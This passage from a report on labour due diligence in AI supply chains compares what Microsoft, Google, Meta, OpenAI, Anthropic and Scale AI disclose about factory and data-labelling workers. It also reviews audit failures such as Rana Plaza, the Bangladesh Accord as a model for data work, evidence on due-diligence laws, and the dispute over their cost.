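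| Cloud services | Customers screened | Harmful uses stopped, and how long they had lasted | Journalists, people under surveillance |
| Data work | Vendors that signed the code | Lowest effective hourly pay; former workers receiving treatment | Unions, former workers |
| Models | Safety tests run | Serious incidents, and how many people received a remedy | Incident databases, clinicians |
| Organisations that use AI | Staff trained | Wrong decisions reversed, by group | Ombudsmen, advice centres |

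Results can also be hard to interpret. If complaints at a vendor rise from 2 to 40 in a year, conditions may have got worse, or workers may have started to trust the complaints channel. A survey that the vendor does not control would help distinguish between these explanations. Good results don't prove that due diligence was done either. Pay can rise, for example, because a rival vendor has opened nearby.

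An outsider should therefore ask a company to describe one problem from start to finish: who found it, when, who decided what to do, what that cost, and what the affected people received. A company with a working process can answer without naming anyone. It should also be able to name something the process stopped, such as a contract, a sale or a release. If a large company has never lost a supplier or a customer because of its due diligence, the process probably has little influence.

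### What Microsoft, Google and Meta publish about factories

Microsoft publishes the most useful figures of the companies compared here. Its *Human Rights Transparency Report* for the 2025 financial year lists audit findings under each heading of its supplier code. The findings total 614, of which suppliers had resolved 579. The largest group, 75 findings, concerns working hours and rest days. Microsoft's *Advancing responsible sourcing and integrity in our supply chains* also links to lists of its top 100 production suppliers and of the smelters in its device supply chain, so a union or journalist can check a factory independently.

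The findings are hard to interpret. Microsoft reports that it found no forced labour among its device and cloud hardware suppliers, yet the table has 34 findings under the heading that prohibits forced labour. Both can be true, because a finding may concern a missing policy rather than a worker who cannot leave. The table gives neither the number of workers affected nor the number of audits, and 614 findings would be a far higher rate across 100 audits than across 2,000.

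Only two of the 614 findings concern freedom of association. Much of the world's electronics industry is in China and Vietnam, where workers cannot freely form independent unions, so the low number probably reflects what auditors look for more than what workers experience.

The best evidence of a result comes from the previous year. CCLA, a British investment manager, notes that Microsoft found 13 instances of prohibited recruitment fees and that its suppliers repaid $66,939 to 2,216 workers. That is about $30 each, far less than the $1,900 that a Taiwanese broker could legally charge over three years. The workers may have paid only small fees, perhaps for medical checks, or they may have got back only part of what they paid. Microsoft could show which is true by publishing the average fee next to the average repayment.

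Microsoft also surveyed workers at 40 device suppliers by mobile phone. About a third of the 54,938 workers answered, and suppliers then completed 555 improvement actions. Microsoft doesn't report the workers' answers, so readers can't tell whether these actions dealt with the workers' main complaints. Its hotline covers 126 factories, but Microsoft doesn't report how many people called or what they received.

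Google's *2025 Statement Against Modern Slavery* reports 236 on-site audits. Auditors found suppliers keeping workers' identity documents, workers who had paid recruitment fees, and working weeks of more than 60 hours, but Google does not say how often they found these problems. It describes one serious case, in which a supplier restricted workers' movement and provided poor living conditions, and says that a human rights consultancy is working on a remedy. This is a good start on the account an outsider should ask for, though it omits the country, the number of workers affected and the date by which they will receive a remedy. Google's figure of 1,112 participants in its supplier training events measures only activity.

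Meta (2026) reports how well its suppliers conformed to the electronics industry's code and breaks down audit findings by section of the code. Excessive working hours were again the most common problem. Meta assesses every supplier before signing a contract, but its ongoing audits and worker surveys focus on manufacturers. A content moderation vendor would therefore be assessed before signing and reassessed later, but its workers probably wouldn't be surveyed.

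### What they publish about data workers

Johnston judged in 2025 that Microsoft and Google were doing due diligence, at least publicly, while OpenAI and Anthropic fell short of what the CSDDD would require. He faulted OpenAI's supplier code for not defining who counted as a supplier and for giving no data on compliance. Anthropic had no readily apparent supplier code.

OpenAI has since fixed the first problem. The code, as updated on 15 October (OpenAI, 2026), extends to subcontractors and suppliers further up the chain. Its section on data work requires vendors to warn recruits about distressing tasks, provide mental health support where needed, and let workers decline such tasks without losing pay they are legally owed. Vendors may not require unpaid work to meet targets, and they may not stop anyone from reporting a concern to OpenAI or a government. They must give OpenAI their workers'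 contract terms and employment dates on request.

OpenAI's code is more specific about data work than anything in the Microsoft, Google and Meta reports described above. Its main weakness is that it requires only the legal minimum wage, not a living wage. It also contains no figures, so Johnston's second criticism still applies. KnowTheChain, a project that rates companies on forced labour, expects a good supplier code to be public, respect core labour standards, reach second-tier suppliers, and change after outside advice. OpenAI's code could meet all these criteria even if OpenAI had not checked any vendors.

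Anthropic has done less. It says in its Claude Opus 4.8 system card (the safety report published with a model), in a passage reproduced by ConductAtlas, that it works only with data platforms that share its belief in fair pay and follow its wellness standards for workers. Those standards are in its procurement contracts, so labellers can't read them and investors can't compare them with Fairwork's. Anthropic appears to have published no general supplier code as of December 2026.

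The gap between the older and younger companies has therefore narrowed for policies, largely because of OpenAI, but not for evidence. The older companies' evidence is also not much help to a labeller. Google's on-site audits include companies that supply its "extended workforce", which could cover the firms that employ its raters, but Google does not say how many of the 236 audits covered those firms. Meta's *Human rights report* (2026) bases its eight priority risks on an assessment from 2022, before Meta had released its chatbot. The list includes privacy and health but not working conditions, although Meta has been fighting its former moderators in court since 2022. Meta covers suppliers in separate reports, which concentrate on factories.

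Data vendors disclose even less. Scale AI did not sign its modern slavery statement for 2024 until November 2025. It rates the risk to the people who label and write its data as "low-to-moderate" and says it analyses their pay with the Global Living Wage Coalition, warns them about sensitive projects and lets them decline. It also says it has paid nearly $1 billion to hundreds of thousands of people. That would be about $5,000 each for 200,000 people or $1,250 each for 800,000. Without the hours worked, the total doesn't show whether anyone earned a living wage. Scale tracks how quickly partners correct violations but publishes no numbers. The statement also omits the company's reported sudden departure from Kenya and Nigeria.

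Outsiders can fill in a little of what companies don't disclose. Brown University's *Brown student maps the hidden global labor powering AI* (2026) describes an online map, built by the undergraduate Cunyan Ma, that links 13 data labelling firms to 141 customers and 31 countries with work sites. Ma says the map is not comprehensive, but if it lists a company as a vendor's customer and the company's own reports never mention data work, an investor can ask why.

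### Independent scores

No published score measures how well AI companies carry out due diligence along the whole supply chain. The available ratings each cover part of the subject:

- The Foundation Model Transparency Index, run by researchers at Stanford and other universities, asks 100 yes-or-no questions about what developers disclose. In 2025, Anthropic scored 46, Google 41, OpenAI 35 and Meta 31. The average was 40.
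- Ranking Digital Rights scores technology companies on governance, freedom of expression and privacy. Its 2022 scorecard gave Microsoft 50%, Google 47% and Meta 46%. It did not rate OpenAI or Anthropic, and it does not assess working conditions at suppliers.
- KnowTheChain scored 60 technology hardware companies on forced labour in 2022 and found an average of 14 out of 100.
- CCLA's pilot benchmark on modern slavery placed Microsoft in its second tier in 2025, which it calls "evolving good practice".

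The transparency index covers data work most directly. Its first edition, in 2023, included seven questions on data labour, such as where workers live and what they earn. Ten developers earned only 17% of the available points on these questions. The team later changed the index's questions, so scores from different years are not directly comparable.

All four ratings depend heavily on what companies disclose. A company that publishes 600 violations can score above one that never looked for any, which is the right incentive, but a company with excellent policies and badly paid labellers can also score well. The Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *US corporate human rights index Microsoft July 2025* (2025) avoids some of this problem by listing what the company has published on each subject, with the source. Journalists can use this file, and similar ones for Alphabet and Meta, to find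 companies' promises and compare them with workers' accounts.

### How audits fail

On 11 September 2012, a fire at the Ali Enterprises garment factory in Karachi killed more than 250 people, many of them trapped behind barred windows and locked exits. About three weeks earlier, the Italian firm RINA had certified the factory under SA8000, a respected labour standard, relying on a local subcontractor's inspection.

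On 24 April 2013, the Rana Plaza building near Dhaka collapsed and killed 1,134 people. Auditors for a European buyers' programme had visited at least two of the garment factories inside, but they had checked working conditions and not the building's structure. Large cracks had appeared the day before the collapse, and managers ordered the workers back in. A union strong enough to support workers who refused to go in might have saved more lives than another audit.

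Audits are more likely to miss abuses when visits are announced, because managers can unlock doors, send children home and tell workers what to say. Some factories keep a second set of timesheets for auditors. Sarosh Kuruvilla, a labour scholar at Cornell, analysed tens of thousands of audits in *Private Regulation of Labor Standards in Global Supply Chains* (2021) and found that nearly half relied on false or unreliable information. Google describes its formal audits as "announced", although its staff can report what they notice at other times.

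Auditors also have a reason to please whoever pays them. The best evidence comes from an experiment on pollution audits in Gujarat, India, which Esther Duflo, Michael Greenstone, Rohini Pande and Nicholas Ryan published in 2013. Plants there normally chose and paid their own auditors, who reported that 7% of plants broke the limit on particles in smoke. Independent checks found that 59% did. For a random group of plants, the researchers assigned the auditors, paid them a fixed fee from a central fund and rechecked some of their readings. Those auditors were 80% less likely to report falsely that a plant met the limit, and the plants then cut their pollution.

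A labour audit is harder to recheck than a smoke reading, but the same remedy should work. AI companies could pay into a common fund that assigns auditors to data vendors at random and sends a second team to some vendors unannounced. Google accepts audits from the Responsible Business Alliance's programme partly to reduce "audit fatigue". This is reasonable for suppliers with dozens of customers, but without such checks one careless audit can mislead every buyer that relies on it.

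### The Bangladesh Accord

Three weeks after the Rana Plaza collapse, clothing brands and two global union federations, IndustriALL and UNI, signed the Accord on Fire and Building Safety in Bangladesh. More than 200 brands eventually joined, and the agreement covered about 1,600 factories.

| | Ordinary social audit | The Accord |
|---|---|---|
| Who runs it | Buyer, supplier or audit firm | Brands and unions, with equal votes |
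| Results | Usually confidential | Published for each factory |
| Paying for repairs | Usually the supplier's problem | Brands must make sure the factory can afford them |
| A factory that refuses | Each buyer decides | Every member brand must stop buying from it |
| A brand that breaks its promise | Bad publicity | Binding arbitration, enforceable in court |

By the time the first agreement ended in 2018, factories had fixed about 85% of the hazards found in the initial inspections. The unions had also used the arbitration clause, and in January 2018 one brand agreed to pay $2.3 million, most of it for repairs, to settle a claim that it had not made its suppliers fix hazards in time. Several large North American retailers, including Walmart and Gap, had preferred a separate programme in which unions had no comparable power.

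An agreement like this could suit data work, since a handful of developers buy much of it. It could set minimum pay and limits on workers' exposure to disturbing content, and require developers to fund counselling and results to be published for each vendor. Teleperformance's agreement with UNI is a weaker model because the technology companies that set the prices are not parties to it.

Applying the model of the Bangladesh Accord on garment factory safety to AI data work poses two major difficulties. First, working conditions are harder to inspect. An engineer can photograph a locked fire door and check it again in a month, but a daily quota can change overnight and many labellers work at home. Task logs could solve part of this problem if vendors had to hand them over. Second, clothing brands signed the Accord under worldwide pressure after the Rana Plaza collapse killed more than a thousand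 people in one morning. Trauma among content moderators accumulates slowly and has not produced similar pressure.

### Have due diligence laws changed conduct?

The United Kingdom has the longest record of the four countries with relevant studies. In 2019, four years after the Modern Slavery Act became law, an independent review for the British government estimated that about 40% of the companies it covered were not complying. In 2022, the Financial Reporting Council, which regulates British auditors, found that about one in ten of the 100 large companies it examined had no modern slavery statement. Larger companies do publish statements because of the act, but neither study showed that it had reduced forced labour.

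Australia's results are similar. In 2022, the Human Rights Law Centre and its partners compared companies' first and second statements under the Modern Slavery Act and found that more than half of the commitments made in the first had not been fulfilled. John McMillan's official review in 2023 concluded that there was "no hard evidence" that the act had yet brought meaningful change for people in modern slavery. He recommended penalties and a duty to carry out due diligence, both of which the act lacks.

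The French and German laws do impose that duty. In 2021, the campaign groups Sherpa and CCFD-Terre Solidaire counted 263 companies that they believed the French law covered and could find no vigilance plan for 44 of them. That is much better than the British estimate, although the groups had to build the list because the state published none. Notices and lawsuits have since made some companies, including La Poste, rewrite their plans. No one has measured whether the law changed wages or injuries at French companies' suppliers.

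Workers got money in at least one German case. In the summer of 2023, lorry drivers, mostly from Central Asia and the Caucasus, stopped work at the Gräfenhausen service area and said that their Polish employer owed them more than €500,000. BAFA, which enforces the German act, began asking companies whose goods the drivers carried what they knew. The drivers received payment that autumn. Their strike, a hunger strike and television coverage probably did more than the law to get them paid, but the law gave well-known companies a reason to care about a haulier several contracts away. Data labellers are in a similar position, but they can't put pressure on companies by blocking a motorway car park.

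Comparing companies covered by a law with similar ones outside it gives stronger evidence. Guoman She made this comparison for California's supply chain act in *The Real Effects of Mandatory Nonfinancial Disclosure* (2022). Covered companies did more due diligence and their suppliers' human rights performance improved, especially where campaigners or shareholders were already applying pressure. This suggests that disclosure laws can help workers when someone reads the disclosures. The study looked at companies that sell goods, so the result may not hold for data vendors, which few campaigners watch.

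Laws can also hurt workers if companies respond by leaving poor countries, as buyers of Congolese minerals did after 2010. In a 2022 survey by the employer-funded German Economic Institute, about one company in eight expected to withdraw from countries with weak governance because of the German act. The act had not yet taken effect, and companies may have exaggerated while lobbying against it.

### The dispute over cost

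Businesses and governments that pressed the EU to cut back the CSDDD argued that due diligence was making Europe less competitive. Mario Draghi's 2024 report on European competitiveness called the EU's rules on sustainability reporting and due diligence a major regulatory burden. In May 2025, the German chancellor, Friedrich Merz, and the French president, Emmanuel Macron, called for the EU to abandon the directive. Qatar had threatened to stop selling gas to Europe if the EU fined its state energy company.

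Smaller suppliers had particularly good reason to complain, since a firm with 80 employees may fall outside every due diligence law and still receive a different questionnaire from each of its 30 large customers. Johnston adds that high compliance costs can protect large AI companies from smaller competitors, which can't afford to hire outside firms to do the work.

Supporters of the rules reply that the direct costs are small. A 2020 study for the European Commission estimated them at less than 0.009% of revenue for large companies and 0.14% for small and medium-sized ones. For a company at the directive's current revenue threshold of €1.5 billion, 0.009% is €135,000 a year, barely enough to pay one experienced employee. That seems too low for a developer that has to trace chips, data centres and labellers in a dozen countries, but even ten times as much would be under 0.1% of revenue.

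The estimate also leaves out the larger cost of acting on what a company finds. Decent terms for Larkfield's labellers added $6,000 to a $12,000 invoice. This is mostly a transfer to people who had been living with low pay and untreated illness, so counting it as a burden on the economy would be misleading. But it is still a cost to Larkfield, which may lose customers to a competitor that pays 5 cents a message. A law that covers both companies removes that disadvantage, which is one reason Unilever, Nestlé, Mars and other large companies asked the Commission in January 2025 not to reopen the directive.

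Supporters also objected to how the Commission made the cuts. In November 2025, the European Ombudswoman found that the Commission's failure to consult properly while preparing them amounted to maladministration. There were simpler ways to reduce the paperwork. Microsoft is working with Amazon and Google on common data standards, so that a supplier could answer many customers in one format. Johnston suggests that AI could make the checks cheaper. Both would mainly reduce the cost of collecting documents, and someone would still have to ask labellers about their working days.
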